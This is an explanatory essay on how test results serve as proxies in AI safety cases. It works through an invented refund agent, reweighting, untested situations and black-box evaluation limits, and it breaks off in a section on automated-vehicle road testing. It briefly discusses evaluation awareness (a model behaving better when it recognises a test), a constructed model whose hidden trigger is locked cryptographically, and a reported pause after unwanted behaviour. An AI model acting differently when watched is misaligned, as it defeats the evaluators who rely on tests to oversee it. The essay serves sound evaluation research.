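# Proxy measurements in safety cases and the conditions of real deployment

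## What a safety case claims and where proxies enter

A safety case is an organised line of reasoning, backed by evidence, for the conclusion that people can use a system safely enough for a stated purpose in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, military aircraft and railways, and AI companies have recently begun to write them for their most capable models. The UK defence standard, as quoted in ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) similarly requires the system to be "safe enough in a given operational context". A claim that a model is safe must therefore specify the use and setting before anyone can build a safety case for it.

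*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s. Safety cases reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, around 2024. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described them as an "aspirational north star". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced them and required a safety review before a model could move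 to its next stage.

Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, which have long been in use, but concede that industries adopted them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. They also recall that the review after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can be reduced to paperwork.

### Claim, argument, evidence, context

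The top-level claim of a safety case is the statement that the developer wants a regulator, a customer or its own managers to accept. The evidence is what somebody has tested, proved or observed, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The operating context specifies who will use the system, for what, and within which limits. *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, has a separate checklist for the operating context. It also distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarises the arguments and can be tidy even when the reasoning is poor. A sound case may need redoing when its context changes. British nuclear site licences require operators to review and reassess their safety cases periodically, according to guidance from the regulator, ONR.

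Evidence can come from sources other than tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also lists formal methods, expert judgement, field data and several other families of evidence. An aircraft maker uses many of these at once. Feakins and colleagues say that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing would be a poor reason by itself to call them safe. They object that much of the work on frontier AI relies on a similarly poor reason, which is that the developer looked for bad behaviour around the time of release and found none.

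Neglect of established safety practice is probably part of the reason AI developers rely so heavily on tests, but the technology also makes the habit hard to break. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that older industries could rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, none of which generative AI offers. A developer who cannot work out a model's behaviour from its design has little except tests to go on before release. The safety case therefore depends more on tests than it would for a jet engine, so it matters a great deal what those tests are proxies for.

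### A refund agent

In an invented example, an online retailer wants a language-model agent to run its customer-service chat. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy and can issue refunds without human approval. The retailer claims that, in ordinary use by its customers, the agent issues a wrong refund in fewer than 5 of 1,000 sessions. A refund is wrong if the policy did not allow it or the amount is incorrect.

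The evidence comes from a test in which the retailer's staff write 2,000 customer conversations and run the agent through them on a copy of the order system filled with made-up orders. A grader, which is a person or model that labels outputs as failures or not, then reviews the transcripts. Here the grader is a second language model given the refund policy. It marks 4 of the 2,000 sessions as wrong refunds, a rate of 2 per 1,000, which appears to be well below the limit of 5 per 1,000.

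But the safety claim is about the share of future sessions, with real customers and real money, in which the agent will pay out wrongly. This share is the claim's target quantity. The rate of 4 in 2,000 conversations is a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the target because they cannot measure the target directly or in time.

### Why nobody can simply measure the real thing

The retailer cannot count customer sessions with the refund agent until after release, when it has already made the decision that the safety case was meant to inform. A trial with a small group of customers reduces this problem, but the retailer must still generalize from the first few hundred customers to the rest.

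Other harms can never be measured directly. Google DeepMind, for instance, has described a dangerous capability as one that significantly helps a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. Habli and colleagues observe that for harm to follow, the non-expert must also have hostile intent and the resources to use what the model supplies. A developer cannot ethically recruit such people, give them the model and measure the harm they cause, so its measurements will be proxies both before and after release.

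Some claims are also about things no one can observe. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls something directly measurable a criterion (such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook) and something abstract a construct (such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness). Evaluators can assess a construct only through indicators. The refund agent is an easy case by this standard, because an auditor with the policy and the payment records could establish for each session whether a refund was wrong. A claim that the agent is "trustworthy" would be much harder to assess.

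OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a case in which the gap between proxy and target mattered in practice. During limited internal use of a model that works alone for long stretches, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and they paused access. The company concludes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. The episode shows that a serious developer's full set of evaluations can miss failures that emerge within a few weeks or months of real work. However, the report is the company's account of its own episode and gives no failure rates, so it can't be used to estimate how large the gap usually is.

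### Four substitutions

Working back from the retailer's claim to its evidence, one finds that the test replaces the real thing in four respects.

| quantity in the claim | what is measured instead | what can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Situations: the sessions that customers will actually start | 2,000 conversations that staff wrote | the mix of easy and hard orders; length; attempts at fraud; requests nobody thought of |
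| Configuration: the agent as customers will meet it | the agent on a copy of the order system, with that week's instructions | slow or failing tools; memory of earlier chats; later changes to model or policy |
| Outcome: money that the retailer pays out wrongly | the grader's label on a transcript | errors the grader overlooks; correct refunds it marks as wrong; payments that do not match the transcript |
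| Behaviour under observation: what the agent does in ordinary service | what it does in sessions that may look like tests | extra care, or other changed conduct, when the agent recognises a test |

In the row on situations, the operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs when the system is in use, and the test profile is how often each kind occurs in the evaluation. Anyone who writes tests chooses a test profile, even if they have never heard the term. If the retailer's staff write one conversation for every clause of the refund policy, a clause that comes up twice a year gets as much weight as one that comes up every hour. A test full of difficult edge cases makes the agent look worse than customers will find it, and a test full of polite customers with simple orders makes it look better. The profile also includes conversation length, because an agent has more chances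 to go wrong in forty messages than in four. OpenAI concluded from its experience with its long-running model that evaluations should match both the distribution and the length of what the model does in deployment.

Configuration means the model together with its tools, memory, instructions, safeguards, computing budget and surroundings. Habli and colleagues stress that an AI system is typically an assembly of models, ordinary software, hardware and human operators, though people tend to speak of testing "the model". The refund agent could apply the policy perfectly in the test and still, with the same language model, pay a customer twice in deployment because the live payment system timed out and the agent tried again.

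For outcomes, the gap is between the label a grader gives a transcript and what actually happened. If an agent writes that it has refunded £20 but enters £200 in the payment system, the transcript can look correct to the grader even though the retailer has overpaid by £180. Checking the payment records closes this gap. The gap is much larger when a developer uses a model's score on exam-style questions as a proxy for its ability to help someone cause harm.

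The last row concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. An agent may notice, for example, that made-up orders have unusually neat numbers or that invented customers never mistype. It could then behave better in the test than in deployment, and the test transcripts would show no problems. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but not deployment.

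### Validity and the bridge between test and use

Psychologists have terms for judging such substitutions because they have long had to measure things that can't be seen, such as intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, which in this case depends on whether the grader's labels correctly identify wrong refunds. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test, such as whether the rate of 2 per 1,000 would hold with other customers and a live order system. Evaluation awareness undermines both, because the test then measures how the agent acts when it suspects it is being tested, and it may act differently in deployment.

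Salaudeen and colleagues argue that validity depends on the claim someone draws from a test as well as on the test itself. Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook requires relatively little justification, because the two kinds of problem share techniques. Concluding that it reasons like a human expert requires much more, because that claim goes much further beyond what was tested. The retailer's evidence fully supports only a narrow claim, that one grader found 4 wrong refunds in these 2,000 conversations on this setup, and any broader claim needs further argument.

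The argument depends on bridge assumptions, which state how test results relate to what will happen in deployment. "The tests are representative" is a bad one because it is hard to say what would count against it. A more useful one might be that orders paid partly by gift card make up no more than 2% of live sessions, which the retailer can check against its sales records. A reviewer can also look for a defeater, a specific reason why a step in the safety case may not hold. For example, gift card orders might exceed 2% in the weeks after Christmas.

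Some writers of safety cases leave out the bridge assumption, which connects the evidence to the claim. In one published framework for a case about cyberattacks, Feakins and colleagues found that the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument in between. General-purpose models present a deeper difficulty. Habli and colleagues note that frontier safety cases usually deal with a model's capabilities in isolation from any specific deployment environment, so there are no defined deployment conditions for a bridge assumption to connect the evidence to.

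Developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so they often argue that the system is safe because it is unable to do the harmful thing. This inability argument is reasonable up to a point. If the model can't plan a cyberattack, it hardly matters how often users ask it to, so the argument doesn't need an operational profile. But it does depend on whether the test measured ability, and on whether the tested configuration was as capable as any that users will put together later. A model that fails a task with no tools and a small computing budget may well pass it with tools and a larger budget.

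### Noisy proxies and invalid ones

A proxy can miss its target in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is noise, or error due to chance. With only 2,000 sessions, the retailer's count of 4 could easily have been 2 or 6 in another set of similar conversations. More data reduces this error. With 200,000 sessions, chance would usually shift the measured rate by no more than about 0.2 per 1,000.

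Collecting more data of the same kind does not correct the error from an invalid proxy. Suppose the agent gets confused by orders paid partly by gift card and issues a wrong refund in 4% of those sessions, against 0.1% of all others. Suppose also that the bridge assumption is false because such orders make up 2% of the test conversations, as the staff assumed, but 20% of real traffic. Then the wrong-refund rate is a little under 2 per 1,000 in the test and almost 9 per 1,000 in service, well over the limit of 5. If the retailer pays for 200,000 more test conversations with the same mix, it will get a very precise estimate of the wrong rate. The usual margin of error would shrink, because it reflects only random sampling error, and managers would become more confident in a false claim.

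Most real proxies are both noisy and somewhat invalid, and the test results alone are seldom enough to tell how noisy or how invalid they are. A proxy that is invalid for one claim may still work well for a narrower one. The retailer could rewrite its tests to match its sales records, which would expose the problem, or it could keep the tests and narrow the operating context by sending every gift-card order to human staff. With those orders removed, the agent's rate on the remaining sessions would be about 1 per 1,000.

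## When a test result supports a claim about deployment

The gift-card error follows from arithmetic that applies to any test. Sort all possible sessions into situations. Each situation contributes its frequency multiplied by the agent's failure rate in it, and the overall failure rate in use is the sum of these contributions. The failure rate in a test is the same sum with the test's frequencies:

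deployment risk = Σ p(s) × f(s)

test risk = Σ q(s) × f(s)

Here s is a situation, p(s) is its frequency in use, q(s) is its frequency in the test, and f(s) is the failure rate when it occurs. The two sums agree if the test profile matches the operational profile or if the system fails equally often in every situation. They can differ only if the failure rate varies and the test gives the wrong weight to situations where failure is more common.

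Suppose the refund agent handles short sessions well and long ones badly:

| kind of session | wrong refunds per 1,000 | share of tests | share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 1 | 95% | 60% |
| long | 20 | 5% | 40% |

The test measures 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 wrong refunds per 1,000 sessions, well under the retailer's limit of 5. In deployment, the rate will be 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 20 = 8.6. The grader made no mistakes, and the agent behaves the same way in the test as in deployment. The whole difference comes from the mix of session lengths. Long sessions make up 5% of the test but 40% of deployment, and they produce 19 more wrong refunds per 1,000 sessions than short ones (0.35 × 19 = 6.65).

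A second retailer, with long sessions making up only 10% of its traffic, would see a rate of 2.9 from the same agent and could release it. The agent's reliability therefore depends on the user's traffic. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this point in its title and also asks assessors to specify what counts as a failure, since users' requirements differ too. The approach comes from software engineering. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) applied it to neural networks and kept the usual assumption that the test set represents the operational profile. That assumption is much harder to defend for a general-purpose language model.

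Both sums also use the same f(s), which is itself a bridge assumption. If long test sessions mostly involve patient customers returning several items, while long real sessions mostly involve disputes, the agent may fail at different rates in the two. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends grouping requests of similar difficulty, using features such as the type of task and the evidence available to the agent. Finer grouping makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer tests in each group.

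### Reweighting and its price

A retailer that knows which of its tests were long can correct the mismatch without running new ones. It weights each test by the share of sessions of that length in deployment, divided by their share in the test. Short sessions get a weight of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and long ones get 0.40/0.05, or 8. In 10,000 tests, the agent would typically fail 9.5 short sessions and 10 long ones. Weighting turns these into 6 and 80, so the estimate is 86 failures in 10,000, which equals the true deployment rate of 8.6 per 1,000.

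The method also extends to the more common case where situations don't divide neatly into two types. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses it to predict how a language model will score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one. Two trained models estimate how probable each prompt is under the old benchmark and under the new one, and the ratio of these probabilities is the prompt's weight.

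The correction can be drastic. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests language models on picking out money laundering among financial transactions. Only 0.1232% of the transactions in one of its full test sets are illicit, so the compact version keeps all of these and just a sample of the legitimate ones. The benchmark reports F1, which combines the share of illicit transactions a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The best model reached 50.6% on the compact set. After weighting back to the full set's frequencies, the best score was 0.2525%, hardly better than the 0.2460% a model would get by flagging everything. The scores fall because each false alarm on the compact set stands for a great many on the full one. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the weighted share of correct alarms was 0.1182%, so a transaction it flagged was slightly less likely to be illicit than one picked at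 random.

The weighting also changed which model ranked first. *AMLworld-Compact* cautions that these orderings do not establish how the models would rank on the full population, but someone choosing a model by its compact score would have had little reason to expect these changes.

What reweighting costs is precision. The 500 long sessions among the retailer's 10,000 tests now carry 40% of the total weight, so a few lucky or unlucky results among them move the estimate a long way. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would carry about as much information:

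effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the effective sample size equals the actual number of observations when all weights are equal and drops towards 1 when a single weight dominates. For the retailer, it is 10,000² divided by about 35,800, or roughly 2,800, so the unequal weights have the same effect as losing more than 7,000 of its tests.

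Even 2,800 is too high. The documentation of *balance* (2023), a software package for correcting biased samples, notes that the formula assumes "haphazard weights", meaning weights unrelated to the outcome. In the refund example, however, the heavily weighted sessions are also the ones that tend to fail. Using the exact variance, we find that the 10,000 tests are worth only about 1,350 sessions drawn from real use. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) goes further and argues that the formula rests on so many approximations that it is hard to defend even as a reasonable estimate. The formula is still useful as a warning, but it can miss problems.

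The loss matters to the retailer because a typical 95% margin around the reweighted 8.6 runs from about 3.7 to 13.5, which includes the limit of 5. The correction removes the bias, but the retailer still cannot tell with confidence whether its agent passes. If it had known the real mix beforehand and written 4,000 long conversations and 6,000 short ones, the margin would have been about 6.8 to 10.4. That range is entirely above the limit, so the verdict would have been clear.

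Reweighting shrinks the effective sample more when the two profiles are further apart. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) used weights to compare pairs of language models on equal terms. The effective sample was 90% of the real one in the median comparison and 14% in the worst of the 120. The loss was much larger in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), which used stored answers to estimate how a model would perform if it wrote N answers to a maths problem and submitted the one with the highest score. Its effective sample fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. Anyone who reports a reweighted result should therefore report the effective sample size with it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) does so, and also reports the share of the total weight that falls on the single heaviest observation.

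Setting the weights also requires knowing the operational profile, and before release the retailer may have only a small log from its old chat system. *More Agents, More Reliable?* therefore uses a range of profiles instead of a single best guess. Suppose the log holds 20 sessions, 8 of them long, and the retailer gives its prior opinion the weight of two more sessions without specifying whether those are long or short. The estimated share of long sessions then lies between 8/22 and 10/22, and the deployment rate between about 7.9 and 9.6 per 1,000. The verdict is the same at both ends of this range, but it would differ if the limit were 9 per 1,000.

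Wrong weights cannot be detected from the test results, however many labels there are. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled responses participants had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, then treated the sample as random. The resulting estimate was about as biased as one from a typical opt-in online survey. The paper recommends drawing test cases by a method that gives every case a known, nonzero chance of selection.

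### Situations that no test reached

The condition that every chance be above zero matters even for rare kinds of session. Suppose 1% of real sessions include a photograph of a damaged item, but none of the tests did. The other 99% keep their mix of short and long sessions, so they contribute 0.99 × 8.6, or about 8.5, wrong refunds per 1,000 sessions. The photograph sessions add nothing if the agent always handles them correctly, and 10 per 1,000 if it always gets them wrong. The deployment rate can therefore be anywhere from about 8.5 to 18.5 wrong refunds per 1,000 sessions.

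Neither reweighting the results nor running more tests of the old kind would narrow that range. The tests included no photograph sessions, so the weight for one would be 0.01 divided by zero, and there are no results to apply it to.

The uncertainty doesn't affect the decision about this agent, because the whole range lies above 5 and the retailer should hold the agent back however it handles photographs. It would matter if the engineers cut the failure rate in long sessions from 20 per 1,000 to 3. The rate across the tested kinds of session would then fall to 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 3 = 1.8, well below 5, but with photograph sessions included it could be anywhere from 1.8 to 11.8. The retailer could claim a pass only if it had some reason to believe that the agent mishandles fewer than about 32% of photograph sessions.

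That assumption is fairly weak and perhaps easy to support. A limit of 1.9 per 1,000 would require a far stronger one, that the agent gets photograph sessions wrong less than about 1.2% of the time. Without any assumption, the improved agent could meet the limit of 5 per 1,000 only if untested situations made up less than about 0.3% of use. A developer who wants to promise one failure in a million would need tests that cover all but a millionth of real use, or an argument about the rest.

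An untested situation can look ordinary. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) gives an example in which someone asks an agent to send a home camera's video stream to a named recipient. If the resident has consented in every test, an agent that checks for consent and one that ignores it will produce the same results. The paper proposes running matched pairs of tests that differ only in whether the resident has consented. This works because someone has already written down consent as a condition that matters, so it doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought of.

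### Two systems with the same test record

In *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Liu turns this observation into a general result about AI agents.

1. An auditor runs a fixed evaluation and reads the transcripts. The evaluation can produce only some of the histories, meaning sequences of messages and actions, that can arise in deployment.
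2. The auditor wants to certify that the risk in deployment is no greater than some limit.
3. Suppose that deployment includes a set of bad histories that the evaluation never reaches.
4. Take a safe system. Imagine another that copies it on every history the evaluation can reach, and fails on the bad ones.
5. Both systems then produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities. Any score, margin of error or red flag that the auditor computes from those transcripts will also come out the same.
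6. If the bad histories are common enough in use, the second system breaks the limit. An auditor whose procedure passes the safe system 95% of the time will pass the unsafe one 95% of the time too.

The result differs from ordinary warnings about small samples because the auditor has made no statistical mistake. It depends on step 4, which requires that the auditor have no grounds for ruling out the second system. Liu states this as a condition on the class of systems under consideration, which must allow behaviour to vary outside the reach of the tests. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in real use would be an example, but the result also holds without deception, as with an agent that never learned to read photographs.

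If the evaluation reaches the bad histories only rarely, the auditor can detect them but needs many episodes. Let ε be the probability that a single test episode reaches one. Liu shows that the auditor then needs on the order of 1/ε episodes to have a fair chance of noticing anything. The chance that m independent episodes all miss is (1 − ε)^m, or roughly e^(−mε), so getting it below 5% takes about 3/ε episodes.

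Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, finds that an auditor needs 2,996 episodes for a 95% chance of encountering the bad situation at least once when ε, the probability that it arises in an episode, is 1 in 1,000. When ε is 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 episodes, and stopping at 10,000 leaves a 37% chance of never encountering it. If the system fails in only half of such encounters, the auditor needs about 60,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

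Srivastava also calculates a minimum error for estimates based on tests that rarely include the relevant cases. Suppose photographs appear in 1% of real sessions but only 1 in 10,000 tests, and one agent always handles them correctly while another never does. After 1,000 tests, any method of estimating the failure rate in deployment will be off by at least 2.3 per 1,000 on average for one of the two agents. If the limit is 5 per 1,000, an error of that size could easily change whether an agent is judged to meet it.

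But ε depends on the test as well as on the system. If the retailer's staff suspect that photographs are a problem and put one into every tenth test, they need about 30 episodes instead of 30,000. The bound is most restrictive when nobody knows where to look. Srivastava proves that in the worst case, choosing each prompt in light of the earlier answers doesn't help. The proof scatters the dangerous inputs over all possible inputs as if at random, so that no answer gives a hint about the next. Real weaknesses probably cluster more than that. An agent that fails on one photograph will tend to fail on others, and a tester who notices can follow it up.

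### When evidence settles a decision

A release decision doesn't require knowing the exact deployment rate. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) bases its criterion on this point. It groups together all systems that would produce the same evidence, and defines the evidence as complete for a decision if, within every group, all the systems call for the same decision. If systems in a group call for different decisions, the evidence cannot settle the matter for that group.

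Five versions of the refund agent make a small example. Chance is left out, so each agent's reweighted test rate is exact, and all rates are per 1,000 sessions:

| agent | rate in tests, reweighted | rate in photograph sessions | rate in use | right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | release |
| B | 1.8 | 200 | 3.8 | release |
| C | 1.8 | 1,000 | 11.8 | hold back |
| D | 8.6 | 0 | 8.5 | hold back |
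| E | 8.6 | 1,000 | 18.5 | hold back |

A test rate of 8.6 is enough to make the decision, because the retailer should hold back both D and E, even though their failure rates in use differ by a factor of two. A test rate of 1.8 is not enough, because A and C look alike in the tests but call for opposite decisions. If C were not a real possibility, 1.8 would be enough, even though A and B fail at different rates in use.

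In symbols, let E map each system to its evidence and D map each system to the right decision. The evidence is complete exactly when D can be written as a function of E alone, so reprocessing incomplete evidence cannot make it complete. A confidence interval, a calibration score or a better average is a function of E, so it takes the same value for A and C. Telling them apart requires new information, such as a test with photographs or a fact about how the agent works. Sending photograph sessions to human staff, as with the gift-card orders, would also make A, B and C all safe to release.

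Mansouri and Arai applied the criterion to public scientific datasets, where they could look up the right decision afterwards. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests on chemicals, they used the results of seven laboratory assays as evidence for deciding the result of another, SR-p53. They report that 97.9% of the cases were mixed in this sense, but a simple rule that followed the majority in each group was wrong about only 1.19% of compounds not used to derive it. One compound with a different result makes even a large group mixed, so a high share of mixed groups is a poor guide to how often decisions go wrong.

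When the procedure decided only the clear cases and ordered the missing assay for all others, errors fell to 0.027%. But only 0.66% of cases were clear, so nearly all of them needed the assay. The researchers calculated that this is worthwhile only if an assay costs less than 1.18% of the cost of a wrong decision. In JARVIS, a materials database, the evidence was a prediction of how much energy it takes to form a material, and the decision concerned the material's electronic band gap. The simple rule was wrong 20.3% of the time there, and the extra measurement was worth making at up to 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. The evidence was incomplete in both datasets, but the incompleteness mattered far more in JARVIS.

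A safety case should therefore address the consequences of the gap as well as its existence. Mansouri and Arai allow for this with a looser version of the criterion, which accepts evidence if a single decision comes within a small loss of the best decision for each system in the group. For a refund agent the loss is money, and a retailer could reasonably tolerate some of it. For a model that might help somebody build a weapon, one system whose best decision differs from the others' could be the only one that matters.

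### How far the worst case reaches

Nobody would build agent C on purpose, so these theorems may be about systems that do not exist. Srivastava partly concedes this, noting that the bounds come from specially constructed models and do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. One of the constructions hides the trigger behind a cryptographic lock to which only the deployment environment has the key. The result no longer holds if the evaluator can compute the lock in the forward direction, and a customer-service agent is unlikely to contain such a lock by accident.

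The objection is a good one, but it relies on knowledge from outside the tests. A forum post, *the limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals*, makes a similar point with deliberately unrealistic examples. The post disputes only that evaluations can support a conclusion without further assumptions, not that they are useful. Anyone who dismisses agent C because agents don't work like that is making a claim about how agents work. That claim belongs in the safety case, where a reviewer can question it.

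Despite the indistinguishability result, Liu concludes that behavioural tests remain useful for finding bugs and for estimating risk over the situations they cover. They can also support a certificate for deployment if something links the tested histories to the real ones. Liu's examples include tests that reach more situations, restrictions on how the system can behave, and trusted non-behavioural evidence.

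Of these, restrictions on behaviour often take the least work. Suppose ordinary software between the agent and the payment system blocks any refund larger than the price of the order. The agent then cannot pay £200 on a £20 order, with or without photographs, and the retailer can confirm this by reading a few lines of code. The restriction removes only some of the bad possibilities, because the agent can still refund an item that the policy excludes.

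Mansouri and Arai used a simulation to measure how much a restriction can contribute. The benchmark recorded one quantity, but the right decision also depended on a hidden one. When they knew only the range of the hidden quantity, they could certify 16.1% of the candidates. When they added a correct formula that tied the hidden quantity closely to the recorded one, they could certify 97.0%, and none of the certificates was false. They knew the formula was correct because they had built it into the simulation. Developers of language models seldom have such a formula, and a wrong one could have produced false certificates just as easily.

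The other candidate is evidence from inside the model. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model is in a particular state. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governments now ask for. It considers internal evidence feasible today for narrow claims when the laboratory cooperates, but it also calls the approach a hypothesis to test and warns that people may mistake a replicated probe result for proof of the property itself.

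Srivastava offers a more optimistic theorem, in which the rarity of the bad situation in tests no longer matters once the evaluator has a working probe. Probes may well prove valuable in safety cases, but this theorem gives little reason to think so, because it assumes that the evaluator has a sample of inputs from deployment. An evaluator with such a sample could usually run the model on it and count the failures. To estimate the risk to within 1 per 1,000 with 95% confidence, using a probe that is right 90% of the time, the formula requires about 150 million samples. Counting failures requires fewer than 2 million by the same kind of bound. The preprint also prints an earlier, insufficient version of the formula next to its correction, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact constants.

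Some bridge assumptions are about the system's environment, and the developer can check these after release. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes this approach for conventional software. Engineers prove before release that a component works if its environment behaves in a stated way, then attach a monitor that raises an alarm when the environment behaves differently. The retailer could similarly monitor the share of sessions with photographs. Its assumption that the agent mishandles fewer than 32% of those sessions is harder to monitor, because somebody has to look at the photographs and work out what each refund should have been.

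*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proposes recording all this in a certificate that states a bound on reliability, the assumptions behind it and the scope within which it holds, including the task mix and model version. For the improved refund agent, the bound would be 5 wrong refunds per 1,000 sessions. The assumptions would cover how the agent handles photographs and how closely test sessions resemble real ones of the same length. The scope would be traffic with about 40% long sessions and at most 1% photographs. If a sales promotion raised the share of photographs to 3%, the certificate would lapse even if the agent had not changed.

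## Failure-free driving as evidence for automated vehicles

To bound a system's failure rate in real use, a developer can run it under real conditions and count the failures. Makers of automated vehicles have done this on public roads for years. Statisticians have worked out in some detail how much evidence of safety a mile without a crash provides, and it is less than one might expect, even though the roads and traffic are real.

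### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails with probability f on each trial, independently of the other trials. Its chance of getting through n trials without failing is roughly e^(−nf), which falls to 5% when nf is about 3. If f were above 3/n, the system would get through n trials without failing less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

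By this rule, the refund agent would need about 600 sessions without a wrong refund to show a rate below 5 per 1,000. A clean record over 2,000 sessions would support an upper bound of 1.5 per 1,000, but the retailer found 4 wrong refunds in 2,000 sessions, which raises the bound to about 4.6. That is just under the limit of 5, and it applies to real use only if the tests resemble it.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. An automated car would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. According to Fortune (2016), the most any developer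 had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died, that distance could only have ruled out a death rate more than about 210 times the human one.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries. Their comparison with existing fleets is now out of date. Four years later, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) put the total for Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, at more than 20 million miles. But the 275 million miles required stays the same as fleets grow, because it depends only on the death rate and the chosen confidence level.

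### Conservative Bayesian inference

A carmaker usually has some evidence about how safe its car is before test driving begins. For example, the car may have a simple emergency-stop system that uses no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it on the results. But hardly anyone can defend a complete prior, and when the data contain few or no failures, the answer depends largely on the prior's details.

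Conservative Bayesian inference gets around this by asking for less. Zhao and colleagues apply it to road testing as follows:

1. State only the beliefs that the evidence can support. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor also accepts that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail.
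2. Consider every prior consistent with those beliefs.
3. Update each of them on the miles driven, and calculate the resulting confidence in the claim, here that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.
4. Report the lowest confidence found.

When there have been no deaths, the worst prior gives a 90% probability to a car that only just meets the goal and 10% to one that only just misses the claim. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for a 95% probability. This takes 69 million death-free miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident that the car meets the goal, it takes 476 million.

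The reduction in required test miles comes almost entirely from the 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal. A car no safer than a human driver would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car that met the goal would have about a 99% chance. A road test without a death therefore only roughly doubles the odds that the car meets the goal. A reviewer should probably examine the basis for the 90% more closely than the mileage.

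The method cannot support a claim that the car is better than its engineering goal, however long the clean record, because the assessor stated no belief about that. Once people have died, it also requires far more driving than a standard analysis. If a fleet has had 43 deaths and its maker wants to claim a rate 20% below the human one, a standard analysis that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 6.4 billion miles, while the conservative analysis requires about 79 billion. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound isn't the one that gives the highest expected death rate, and using one in place of the other makes the answer too optimistic.

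### New software and new cities

Both RAND's calculation and the conservative one assume that the car stays the same, that the mix of driving conditions stays the same, that each mile is independent of the others, and that somebody records every failure. Real test programmes break all four assumptions.

Developers update their software constantly, and strictly speaking each update sets the count of miles back to zero. A developer will naturally reply that the new version is surely no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated what that reply is worth when the old version has 69 million death-free miles behind it:

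| confidence that the new version is no worse | further death-free miles it needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one needed from scratch. This is because the assessor has no direct belief that the new version meets the engineering goal, and believes only that it is probably no worse than a version that probably does.

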